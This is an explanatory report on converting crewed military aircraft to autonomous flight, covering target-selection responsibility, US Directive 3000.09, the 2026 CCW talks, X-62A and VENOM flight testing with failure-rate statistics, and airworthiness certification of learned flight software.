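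Analysts expect China to send the J-6s ahead of other aircraft in a war over Taiwan, so that the defenders waste expensive missiles on them. This would be a sensible use of old fighters, but China has not published such a plan. It also has not explained how the J-6 finds a target or whether an operator can call it off. Terrain matching compares the ground below with a stored map, which suits a flight to fixed coordinates. If the J-6 flies this way, people choose the target before take-off and the software only navigates.

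On 2 April 2024 a light aeroplane dived into a building near Yelabuga in Tatarstan, about 1,200 km from Ukraine and close to a factory where Russia makes attack drones. Video shows the impact, and analysts identified the aircraft from its shape as an Aeroprakt A-22, a two-seat Ukrainian sport aeroplane. Russian officials said it hit a hostel and injured people.

Ukraine has not released enough detail to show who made the last decisions in that attack. An operator may have watched through a camera and steered the aircraft into the building, or the aircraft may have flown to coordinates that a planner entered hours earlier. Ukraine may have meant to hit the hostel, or it may have aimed at the factory and missed. If an operator chose the hostel on a screen, that operator is directly responsible for the choice. If a navigation error caused the impact, the responsible person is whoever decided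 that the navigation was accurate enough to use near a hostel.

Other conversions have served as decoys. During the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan reportedly flew old An-2 biplanes without crews towards Armenian positions so that Armenian air defences would fire and reveal their locations. The operator of an unarmed decoy doesn't have to identify a target, but someone still decides when to follow the decoy with an attack.

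### Who answers for the harm

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, and in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly end up protecting the technology's reputation. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the systems' design.

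A monitoring pilot could easily be blamed for a decision that others helped make. Suppose software proposes 30 targets in an hour, the pilot has ten seconds for each, and one turns out to be an ambulance. There will be a record that the pilot consented, but it may be much harder to establish who decided that ten seconds was long enough. The K-MAX crash in Helmand is a more encouraging precedent, since the investigators blamed the helicopter's programming as well as its operators. But nobody was hurt, and the pressure to blame one person would probably be greater after an attack on civilians.

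The usual military reply is that the commander remains responsible. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on these weapons, supports this view by requiring the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. A commander who sends a search-and-attack aircraft over a crowded town can't excuse the deaths by saying the software picked the targets, because the commander knew what kind of weapon it was and where it was going.

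This reply is persuasive when the harm was foreseeable but weaker when it was not. International law holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal, which an honest mistake usually is not. The philosopher Robert Sparrow concluded in *Killer Robots* (2007) that for some weapons nobody could fairly be held responsible, because neither the programmer nor the commander could have predicted what the machine would do. In the example of the scattered tanks, Just Security likewise finds it unclear how a court could hold the commander who approved the original target responsible for unlawful attacks after the formation broke up.

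The state that launched an attack can owe compensation regardless of who operated the weapon, but compensation doesn't identify the person who should have decided differently. The tracing condition is useful here because it applies before anything goes wrong. It requires someone who understands the weapon well enough to answer for it, and if an air force can't name that person, it has a reason not to launch.

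### The American rule

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets" without further operator input after someone switches it on. If an operator can watch it and stop an attack in time, it is "operator-supervised" but still autonomous. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group might be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft.

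A pilot who selects one launcher for the software to attack is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If a commander instead tells the aircraft to destroy any launcher it finds in a valley, the same aircraft is an autonomous weapon, even if somebody is watching. How much of the flying the software does hardly affects this classification. A learned agent could fly every turn of a dogfight, and the jet would still be semi-autonomous as long as it attacked only the opponent its pilot had selected.

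The directive requires the design of both kinds of weapon to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the commanders and operators who use them, but it does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the phrase refers to broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not to manual control of it. In 2018 the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. The directive does not ban weapons that select their own targets, since it provides a way to approve them.

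This flexibility is useful because a system defending a ship against a dozen missiles may have to fire before anyone could approve each shot, and requiring approval could kill the crew. But outsiders can check very little against the word "appropriate", so the directive limits weapons mainly through its more specific requirements. A weapon must complete an attack within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, or else stop or request more input. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

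Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Before fielding, they must verify that tests were realistic, that training is adequate and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

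Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though they still need ordinary testing and approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects such as missiles and not at people;
- supervised systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on operations, with the same restriction;
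- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

An optionally piloted aircraft with a supervised system for shooting down incoming missiles could qualify for an exemption from the senior review whether or not anyone was aboard. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms such as the RUC-60, even though the helicopter can choose its route, its landing site and its response to an obstacle. If the Army mounted guns on it, the directive would apply even if the guns' only autonomous function was helping a crew to track a target. The directive also covers changes to existing weapons, so the F-16's decades of service with pilots would not exempt it from the review.

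Senior approval is required before formal development and again before fielding, which leaves more room for experiments. For most programmes, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, and "fielding" means operational use, excluding tests and exercises. VENOM's research flights may therefore need neither approval, even if an agent practises choosing opponents, although the Air Force has not explained how it classifies the flights. Flying without these approvals is reasonable while the weapons are simulated, but engineers may have settled how a pilot gives consent well before senior officials first see the design.

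### A revision with no public text

In early June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). According to Just Security, the presidential memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. That deadline fell around the start of September, but no updated directive appears to have been published by early December, so the January 2023 version remains the latest public one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance issued on 2 December to organise it.

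A revision could take effect without the public seeing it. Under a 2023 law described by the Congressional Research Service, the secretary of defense must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but this notice does not make the change public. Congress has since required an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 also requires notice of any waiver. These laws help Congress find out what the Pentagon has done, but they don't restrict what it may approve.

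Some members of Congress want a firmer limit. In March 2026, after the Pentagon clashed with the AI company Anthropic over the use of the company's models in fully autonomous weapons, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act. Her bill would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without a human's authorisation. That is much closer to a human-in-the-loop rule than anything in the directive. Its practical effect would depend on what counts as authorisation. A pilot's consent to each shot would clearly count, but a commander's order to attack any tank in an area might too.

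Just Security recommends clarifying how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group", and gives the scattered tanks as a case the present wording leaves open. It also points out that an army can run a weapon as semi-autonomous purely by policy. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision on each attack. On a converted fighter with similar software, a change of orders could move the choice of target from the pilot to the computer without any modification to the aircraft.

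### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts certain weapons. Decisions need consensus, so any member can block them. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the treaty's group of experts agreed on "elements" for a possible future instrument. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements characterise lethal autonomous weapons, affirm that the law of war applies to them and require "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks comply with it. They also include measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

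Just before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch recorded its understanding that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. This could affect converted fighters. If an F-16's software could select targets by itself, but the Air Force intended it to attack only those the pilot had chosen, the aircraft could count as semi-autonomous under the American directive but would apparently be a lethal autonomous weapon under in den Bosch's reading.

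The two texts agree more closely on groups of targets. In den Bosch explained that a "specific group" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and leave the system to find examples, the weapon counts as autonomous. Delegations disagreed about whether timing also matters. According to a United Nations transcript, one objected to a draft's reference to "the moment of engagement" because it thought people had already made the critical judgment when they determined the target. On that view, a strike on fixed coordinates after a seven-hour flight is still a human decision, however much has changed at the target.

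The provisions on human control are more specific than the word "meaningful". In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty said the draft then called for a responsible chain of command, limits on the type of target and on the time, area and number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon. It also allowed only a human to change the weapon's targets or mission parameters. Limiting the one-way aircraft in the earlier example to 20 square kilometres instead of 560 would keep its search much closer to what the commander had considered.

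Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to the draft. In the final version, negotiators removed the draft's references to ethical considerations and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Several of these closely resemble what Roff and Moyes had asked for. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the elements still require people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

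The elements do not bind any state. Turkey stated for the record that they create no new legal obligations and do not require constant direct human control. It also understood them to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits a person had authorised beforehand. That interpretation would permit most of what the American conversions do now, and much more.

The CCW's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of the 21st, did not open the formal negotiations that supporters of a treaty had hoped for. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts received a mandate to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States put off deciding whether it will be binding. By the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' count, 98 states supported a binding instrument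 or were open to one.

Accounts of who prevented a stronger result differ mainly in emphasis. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" during the last night. Both were gone by 3:30 a.m. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to two EU diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Russia argued that existing law was sufficient and had told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

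Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Swiss view has some merit, since the experts now have an agreed text to build on and a deadline. But the same states can block a binding rule in 2028. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that supporters will have to pursue one outside the CCW. Such a treaty could set a standard for the countries that joined it, but it would not bind the United States, Russia or China unless they joined.

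## What flight tests show

Before US forces field an autonomous weapon, senior officials must verify that its tests were realistic. Flight tests of converted aircraft have mostly had the more basic aim of finding out whether software can fly the aircraft without endangering it or anyone nearby. Testers hand over control to the software in steps, and each step must produce evidence that the next is reasonably safe.

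### From the simulator to an empty cockpit

Testing starts in simulation. The software runs on ordinary computers and flies a mathematical model of the aircraft, so a crash does no damage and engineers can repeat a manoeuvre thousands of times. They move on when the software does its task and stays within its limits across the planned test conditions. Next they run it on the computer that will go into the aircraft, while a simulator supplies the sensor readings. This can expose faults that did not appear in the model, such as a computer that takes a tenth of a second to respond when the modelled response was instant. Before flying the X-62A, DARPA's dogfighting teams also ran simulated battles in which computers controlled every participant, according to Search. Engineers then test the aircraft on the ground. For VENOM, this meant months of checks on the engines, the autonomy kit and the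 test instruments, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

On early flights, a pilot can fly the aircraft while the software receives live sensor data and computes commands that go only to a recorder. The Have Raider team used the X-62A's collision-avoidance system this way. This is a good test of whether software can spot another aircraft but a poor test of how it flies. If the software would have chosen a heading 5 degrees away from the pilot's, then after ten seconds at 200 metres a second the aircraft is about 170 metres from where the software would have put it. From then on, the software is reacting to a situation it would not have got into. Engineers eventually have to let it move the controls, but first they need to know that its commands made sense on real data and that the pilot can disconnect it.

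Flights with a safety pilot come next. The main evidence for whether the aircraft can fly with nobody aboard is how often that pilot had to step in. If the pilot prevents a crash once in 50 flights, the tests could continue for years without an accident, but the empty aircraft would crash about that often. Testers also need to see the software handle faults and lost links without help.

Keeping the cockpit in a converted aircraft makes early flights safer because a pilot can fly the most dangerous parts. On VENOM's first flight under AI control, the pilot took off, handed control to the software in the air and took it back to land, as Aerospace America reported in July 2026. The cockpit can also save time. DARPA had planned to fly its dogfighting agents on small-scale aircraft first, but the X-62A let it skip that phase and save a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents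 Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Engineers can also program the X-62A to handle like a different aircraft, such as the MQ-20 drone, to test a drone's software with a pilot aboard.

### The X-62A campaign

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that two programmes shared 12 flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California between the 1st and the 16th. DARPA's ACE programme practised dogfighting, and the laboratory's own programme practised combat beyond visual range, where the opponent is too far away for a pilot to see. All the opponents were simulated, so an agent that misjudged a pass could not collide with an opposing aircraft.

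EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew different agents for ACE. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told DARPA that the teams met no major problems but found some differences from the simulations. Engineers swapped one programme's agents for the other's in minutes, and the laboratory's team could revise an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours. An official on that team credited this speed largely to the X-62A's safety trips.

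By September 2023, the jet had made 21 test flights for ACE over three periods, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. The teams reprogrammed the agents almost daily during these periods. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software were changed, or about 4,800 per flight.

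In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The agents defended first, then attacked, and finally met the other jet nose to nose. This order probably reflects how much the human pilot could do to keep the jets a safe distance apart. When the agent defends, the human is behind it and can see it and stop closing in. When the agent attacks, the human has to look backwards to judge the gap. In a nose-to-nose pass, the jets are only about a second from meeting at the closest reported distance, so neither side can do much about a late mistake by the other.

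Both sides also agreed on when to stop a mock fight. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* mentions strict criteria for a "knock-it-off," the radio call that ends the fight. One was a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, which leaves a pilot time to recover a jet that is pointing at the ground.

Hefron declined to give the results of the dogfights because they were classified, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Shield AI's co-founder, Brandon Tseng, told TWZ that its fighter agent wins 99.9 percent of engagements. That figure almost certainly comes from simulation, because at that rate it would take about a thousand real fights to lose one. If so, it depends on how good the simulated opponents were. The agents also did only part of a fighter pilot's job. People locked onto the target while the agent flew the jet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets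 in Test*.

### An unused switch and an automatic trip

The safety pilots could disengage the agent independently, and Kohler reports that they never had to use the switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out automatic disengagements. If an agent had pulled too hard, one of the X-62A's safety trips could have cut it off and left the pilot flying the jet without anyone touching the switch.

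Accounts of the dogfights do not say how often the jet's safety features tripped and removed an agent from control. One speaker in a DARPA video quoted by TWZ said that the campaign had no violations of the training rules and that the safety features had been instrumental in letting the team take greater technical risks. The agents may have obeyed the rules unaided, or a trip may sometimes have removed an agent shortly before it broke one. A count of the trips, with the limit involved in each, would help show which explanation is right. For an aircraft that will eventually fly without a pilot aboard, that count matters at least as much as how often a pilot used the switch.

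Kohler's statement also covers only the dogfights, which came at the end of the 21 flights. Pilots may have disengaged earlier versions of the agents, as one would expect in a test programme meant to find faults.

### How much 21 flights can prove

Suppose, generously, that all 21 flights used the same software and that none of them had a failure. Let p be the chance of a failure on any one flight, and assume that the flights are independent, so that the result of one does not affect another. The chance of 21 flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^21. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

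(1 − p)^21 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

Software that failed on 13 percent of its flights would still have a 5 percent chance of completing 21 flights without a failure. The true failure rate may be far lower, but 21 flights are too few to establish that. A single failure would have raised the upper bound on the rate from 13 percent to about 21 percent.

More flights lower the bound slowly. Getting it below 1 percent takes 299 flights without a failure, and below 0.1 percent almost 3,000. The ACE campaign made 21 flights in about ten months, and at that pace 299 flights would take roughly 12 years.

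The flights did not all test the same software, which weakens the inference further. If the four ACE teams shared the flights about equally, each team's agent flew about five times, and five flights without a failure give an upper bound of 45 percent on the failure rate. If engineers changed an agent after every flight, each version flew only once, and the bound rises to 95 percent.

That last figure is too pessimistic if most of the program carries over from one version to the next. Engineers who change a few lines of ordinary code can often work out which functions the change affects and rely on earlier tests for the rest. This is harder with a learned agent because further training can alter many of its internal numbers at once. Retraining an agent to attack better might also unintentionally change how it recovers from a dive. Changes usually fix faults as well, so the latest version may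 well be safer than the flight record suggests, although the record alone cannot establish this.

Engineers can fill part of the gap with simulation. The ACE agents learned through "billions" of simulated runs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Engineers can also repeat test runs after every change. If 100,000 new runs produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.003 percent, but only in the simulator. Suppose 2 percent of real flights involve a condition missing from the simulator, such as a sensor that briefly freezes, and the agent fails in half of those flights. The real failure rate is then at least 1 percent, and no number of simulated runs would reveal it. A campaign of 21 flights would have only about a one in three chance of encountering the condition.

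Flights are therefore useful partly as a check on the simulator. If an agent's speed, turns and height in the air closely match the predictions, engineers have more reason to trust simulated results for similar conditions. In 2025 students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on a project called Have Remy. They trained agents to dodge incoming missiles in simplified simulations with randomised conditions, to find out whether the skill would carry over to the X-62A, Aerospace America reports. The students also gave feedback on software that measures how closely real performance matches the simulated results, according to Defence Industry Europe. Such software could warn testers when an agent has entered conditions where the simulation no longer predicts its performance well.

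Testers can also choose the hard cases instead of waiting for them. The sensor freezes on only 2 percent of flights, so they would need about 500 ordinary flights to see it happen ten times, but they can freeze it on purpose in ten. If the agent gets through all ten, the upper bound on its failure rate in that condition is 26 percent, so frozen sensors can add at most about 0.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Singletary and colleagues asked pilots to try to exceed the limits that Guardrails protected, which makes their 14 test points more informative than 14 routine flights.

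The calculation assumes that the frequency of the hard case is known, which is reasonable for a sensor fault on a cargo flight. But in combat, an enemy who discovers that freezing the sensor defeats the agent will do it as often as possible, and the frequency could rise from 2 percent to 100 percent.

### Real sensors, and ordinary F-16s

James Valpiani, then DARPA's manager for the next stage of this work, said that the agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information, which real sensors do not supply. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin began testing an agent with real sensor data in a project called Have Heat. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that finds aircraft by their heat. This time the agent itself locked onto the target, a T-38 training jet, and used the pod's readings to intercept it. The X-62A completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights,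 according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

Lockheed Martin does not give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. If every attempt succeeded and the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10.5 percent. But intercepts on the same flight share weather, sensor and software. Counting each flight as one trial raises the bound to 31 percent, and a fair figure probably lies between the two. The company also does not say whether the T-38's pilot tried to escape. An opponent who turns, hides against a warm background or releases flares would be a much harder test.

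The school ran a second project, Have Holidays, on the same jet that month. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, by Kohler, reports that the project put another company's agent aboard and tested stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by users. The X-62A is now getting a new radar, and more elaborate tests are due to resume in early 2027.

VENOM moves this kind of testing to ordinary F-16s. Pilots began flying the modified jets at Eglin Air Force Base in June 2026 to check that they worked safely with the new equipment. In July, an agent took control of one in the air. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the 40th Flight Test Squadron has done most of the early testing, but VENOM is a joint effort of the squadron's parent, the 96th Test Wing, and the 53rd Wing. The squadron does developmental testing, which checks whether a system works as designed.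 The 53rd Wing specialises in operational testing, which checks whether ordinary units can use a system for its real purpose. Operational testers often get involved late, when changes are expensive. If they are involved now, they can point out, for example, that a display that suits a test pilot would distract a squadron pilot leading three other aircraft.

The jets will serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which has cost more than $132 million so far and aims to have several aircraft fight together beyond visual range. Valpiani told Aerospace America that the agents will train much as new pilots do, starting with dogfights, then moving to one-against-one fights at growing distances, two against two, and finally four against four, which a new human pilot may need one or two years to master. Keeping the jets apart gets harder quickly, because the number of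 pairs that could collide rises from one in a dogfight to six in two against two and 28 in four against four.

At long range, each side may see the other only as an uncertain mark on a radar display, and either may be trying to create false marks. DARPA's *AIR* lists this uncertainty as a main research problem and calls for models that represent uncertainty about both the enemy and the agent's own side. An agent with such a model could turn to get a better view before it fires, which could reduce the risk of firing at a decoy.

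Long-range tests also rely on a computer model to determine whether a shot would have hit, because the jets fire no real missiles in a mock fight. Dogfight tests largely avoid this weakness because testers can see whether one jet got behind another. Valpiani said the agents will use the same missile models as the rest of the fleet. That makes the comparison with human pilots fair, but if the models overestimate a missile's range, an agent can learn to win with shots that would miss in war.

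He also told Aerospace America that all earlier DARPA and Air Force research on AI combat had simulated some part of the real experience. Have Heat had used live sensor data three months before, though the Air Force did not announce it until August. VENOM's advantage is that it combines live sensor data with the fleet's usual communications and handling in the same jet.

No results from VENOM flights after July appear to have been published by early December 2026. Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* quotes Patrick Highland, who took over AIR from Valpiani, on the plan to move from single aircraft to several. The public evidence from VENOM so far shows that the conversion works and that an agent has flown a converted aircraft, but not how well the agent fights.

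### Safe, useful and supervisable

A successful flight may show only that an aircraft is safe, only that it can do its mission, or only that its pilot can supervise it, and announcements rarely specify which. For example, a helicopter that hovers above its take-off point for an hour is safe but has delivered nothing, while an agent that wins dogfights by passing within 100 feet of its opponent is effective but unsafe. An aircraft could be both safe and effective and still be impossible to supervise if its pilot cannot tell what it will do next.

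| Programme | Does the aircraft stay safe? | Does it perform the mission? | Can a person supervise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights | Switch unused in the dogfights; number of trips not given | Results classified | Trust and workload measured, mostly in simulators and other jets |
| X-62A intercepts | No count of interventions given | 27 intercepts; number of attempts not given | No measurements given |
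| VENOM | An agent has flown the jet; no failure rate given | No combat results yet | A pilot monitors each flight; no measurements given |
| H-60Mx | A similar Black Hawk flew empty in 2022 | The similar helicopter moved cargo in a 2025 exercise | Army planned tests of ground control; no results given |
| RUC-60 | Safety pilots did not intervene at Tullahoma | Avoided obstacles and assessed landing sites; no success rate given | Operators ordered a hold from a distance; workload not given |

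Flight tests have produced the most evidence about safety, partly because teams test it first and partly because they notice safety problems at once. Mission performance is harder for outsiders to judge, since the Air Force has good reasons to keep the results of mock combat secret. Cargo helicopters involve fewer secrets of that kind. The published results of the TALOS trials include a comparison of the software's choices with a pilot's, and Near Earth and the Army could publish similar comparisons for the RUC-60 before it flies without anyone aboard.

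Flight tests have produced the least evidence about supervision. In February 2023, DARPA planned X-62A flights for later that year to help pilots match their trust to the agent's ability, after earlier work in simulators and L-29 trainers. Supervision is hard to test when the software works well, because the pilot has nothing to correct. Testers could solve this by planting faults, for example by programming the agent to drift slowly towards the edge of the test area on one flight in ten. They would not tell the pilot which flight, and would time how long the pilot takes to notice. The X-62A suits this experiment because its safety trips would protect a pilot who never noticed.

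## How a converted aircraft is approved to fly

Each of these test flights needed prior approval, which for a US military aircraft comes from the armed service that operates it, not the FAA. An airworthiness approval is the service's finding that an aircraft in a stated configuration is safe to fly within stated limits. Senior officials separately review whether software may choose a target.

### What an approval covers

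The limits usually include speed, weight, altitude and range. According to *Airworthiness Certification* in AcqNotes, a guide to Pentagon purchasing, a service has to certify an aircraft again after any change to its configuration or flight envelope. The Army therefore has to certify a Black Hawk again after Sikorsky replaces its rods and pulleys with electric actuators, despite decades of experience with the helicopter.

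An approval can also set conditions. For example, one might let a converted Black Hawk fly only with version 12 of its software, below 120 knots, in daylight, over a closed range, and with two safety pilots aboard. The Army would then need a new approval to fly it with version 13, over a town, or without the safety pilots, even if the airframe had not changed.

Experimental permission relies heavily on such conditions. The Army can grant it through an airworthiness release for one aircraft and one set of tests, and the Air Force through a military flight release. Approval for routine service is harder to get because most of the conditions are lifted, and ordinary pilots and mechanics will fly and maintain the aircraft in whatever weather they encounter. For this approval, the Air Force normally issues a military type certificate, which is a finding that the whole design meets the criteria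 agreed for it.

The FAA runs civil certification separately from military approval, but the two can overlap, as with the Army's UH-72, a version of a civil helicopter. An older edition of the military criteria, NPFC's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2008), makes the operating service responsible for approval in every case. It also warns that alterations the FAA has not approved may void the FAA's certification. An uncrewed UH-72 could therefore lose the benefit of its civil certification and require the Army to provide more evidence.

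### Where the criteria assume a pilot

The main US list of airworthiness criteria is the Department of Defense handbook MIL-HDBK-516C, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014), which covers crewed and uncrewed aeroplanes and helicopters. A service's airworthiness authority uses it to draw up a certification basis, the list of criteria that a particular aircraft must meet. The latest revision still calls the handbook guidance that nobody may cite as a requirement. The European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018) revised all its criteria to match the handbook, so the handbook's assumptions also affect European conversions.

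Much of the handbook's wording is deliberately open. The office in charge of each aircraft has to define terms such as "acceptable", according to EverySpec's *MIL-HDBK-516 Rev. B*. An engineer who defines an acceptable view of the landing zone for a helicopter with nobody aboard is deciding, months in advance, part of what a pilot used to decide during the flight.

The handbook's section on scope, as reproduced by the standards library GlobalSpec, says that uncrewed aircraft carrying aircrew or passengers must meet the same requirements as manned ones. This rule is particularly important for optionally piloted aircraft. Any aircraft that may carry patients must meet the requirements for passenger aircraft. The Army could therefore use a Black Hawk with an empty cockpit to evacuate a casualty only if the helicopter met passenger standards, which were written for aircraft with pilots aboard.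 The handbook also treats the control station and data link as parts of the system, so an authority has to examine the ground equipment as well as the helicopter.

The 2008 edition also refers to the pilot's field of view, which lets someone on board see other aircraft and the ground. An aircraft with no crew still has to avoid both, even though an authority could strike out the reference to the pilot's view as irrelevant.

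For more detail, the handbook refers its users to the FAA's regulations, where the assumptions are easier to see. Part 23, the rules for small aeroplanes, expects a pilot to notice problems, make decisions and recover the aircraft:

- Section 23.2605 requires information about an unsafe condition to reach "the crewmember responsible for taking corrective action" in time. With nobody aboard, software has to detect the condition and respond to it, or send a warning to an operator over a working link.
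- Section 23.2600 requires a cockpit where pilots can do their duties "without excessive concentration, skill, alertness, or fatigue". A control station on the ground could meet that standard, but when the link fails, the aircraft has to follow decisions that someone made before take-off.
- Section 23.2135 requires an aircraft that is controllable without "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". If no pilot is flying, the designer has to show that the software can keep control throughout the envelope.

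In *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements*, Cook, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) examined all the Part 23 requirements that refer to or imply a pilot aboard. About 41 percent concern information going to or from the crew, 22 percent concern aerodynamics and handling, and 9 percent concern emergencies on board. They argue that each rule exists to prevent a hazard that remains when the human moves to the ground, so a designer should keep the rule's purpose but change how it is met. For example, a rule that mentions a "pilot of average skill" is mainly meant to ensure that the aircraft performs as its manual states. Test pilots used to judge this from the cockpit, but for an uncrewed aircraft the designer may need extensive simulation, backed by flight tests.

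By this reasoning, conversion has an advantage over a new design because the original aircraft has already met many of the requirements, and test pilots can still fly it to check the rest. A hand-held fire extinguisher is useless with no crew aboard, but the aircraft still needs a way to deal with a fire.

Most of the paper's contributors work for companies that build uncrewed or highly automated aircraft, and they conclude that the existing rules are sufficient. Their method works well for duties that the rules mention but can't find duties that nobody wrote down. Rule-makers had little reason to require "something that notices an odd smell" when every aircraft had a pilot. An authority approving a conversion therefore also needs a list of what crews actually do, which it could compile by watching them work.

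Some requirements can be less strict for an aircraft with no one aboard to be killed in a crash, but the danger to people on the ground remains. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Tailoring an Airworthiness Document to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, considers how to adapt the handbook to this danger where uncrewed aircraft share airspace with crewed ones.

### Why learned software is hard to approve

Conventional software assurance traces each requirement down to code and tests. Suppose an aircraft must not cruise below 300 feet. Engineers derive a requirement for the flight software, such as "if height falls below 320 feet, command a climb". A programmer writes the code, and a tester feeds in a height of 319 feet and checks that the software commands a climb. An inspector can then trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. A line that serves none is suspect, because it might do something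 nobody intended.

A learned agent breaks this chain. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, gives the example of a neural network with thousands of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement such as the 300-foot limit. Engineers can still trace the code that multiplies the weights, but that code is the same whether the agent is good or dangerous. Listing the ways the agent might fail is also hard, because engineers may not be able to identify its abnormal behaviour in advance.

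The amount of evidence required for the software depends on how much harm its failure could cause. Civil aviation uses five design assurance levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a small uncrewed aircraft, even if a failure could make it lose control. A Black Hawk is far too big for that reasoning to apply, so software with sole control of one over a town would probably need level A.

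The FAA also says that when software takes over a task, responsibility shifts from the human operator to the system's designer. In its view, an AI system can do an autopilot's work but cannot be a copilot or be accountable for anything. On a converted aircraft, the engineers who decide what the agent may do therefore take on part of the pilot's responsibility, and reviewers check their decision during the approval process.

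### Isolating, restricting and freezing the software

The easiest way to approve a converted aircraft is to restrict where it flies. If the agent flying it can only crash on an empty range, an authority can accept much weaker evidence that the agent is safe. But an air force cannot choose where it will have to fight, and flights over a range provide little evidence that the same agent is safe to fly over a town.

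Freezing the agent before approval ensures that the version that flies is the one the engineers tested. The FAA distinguishes such "learned" systems from "learning" ones, which keep changing in service and remain, in its view, a research problem. However, freezing does not make the agent's behavior in new situations predictable, and it slows improvement because each new version needs its own assurance. If approval takes three months and an enemy changes tactics every month, the approved agent will always be out of date.

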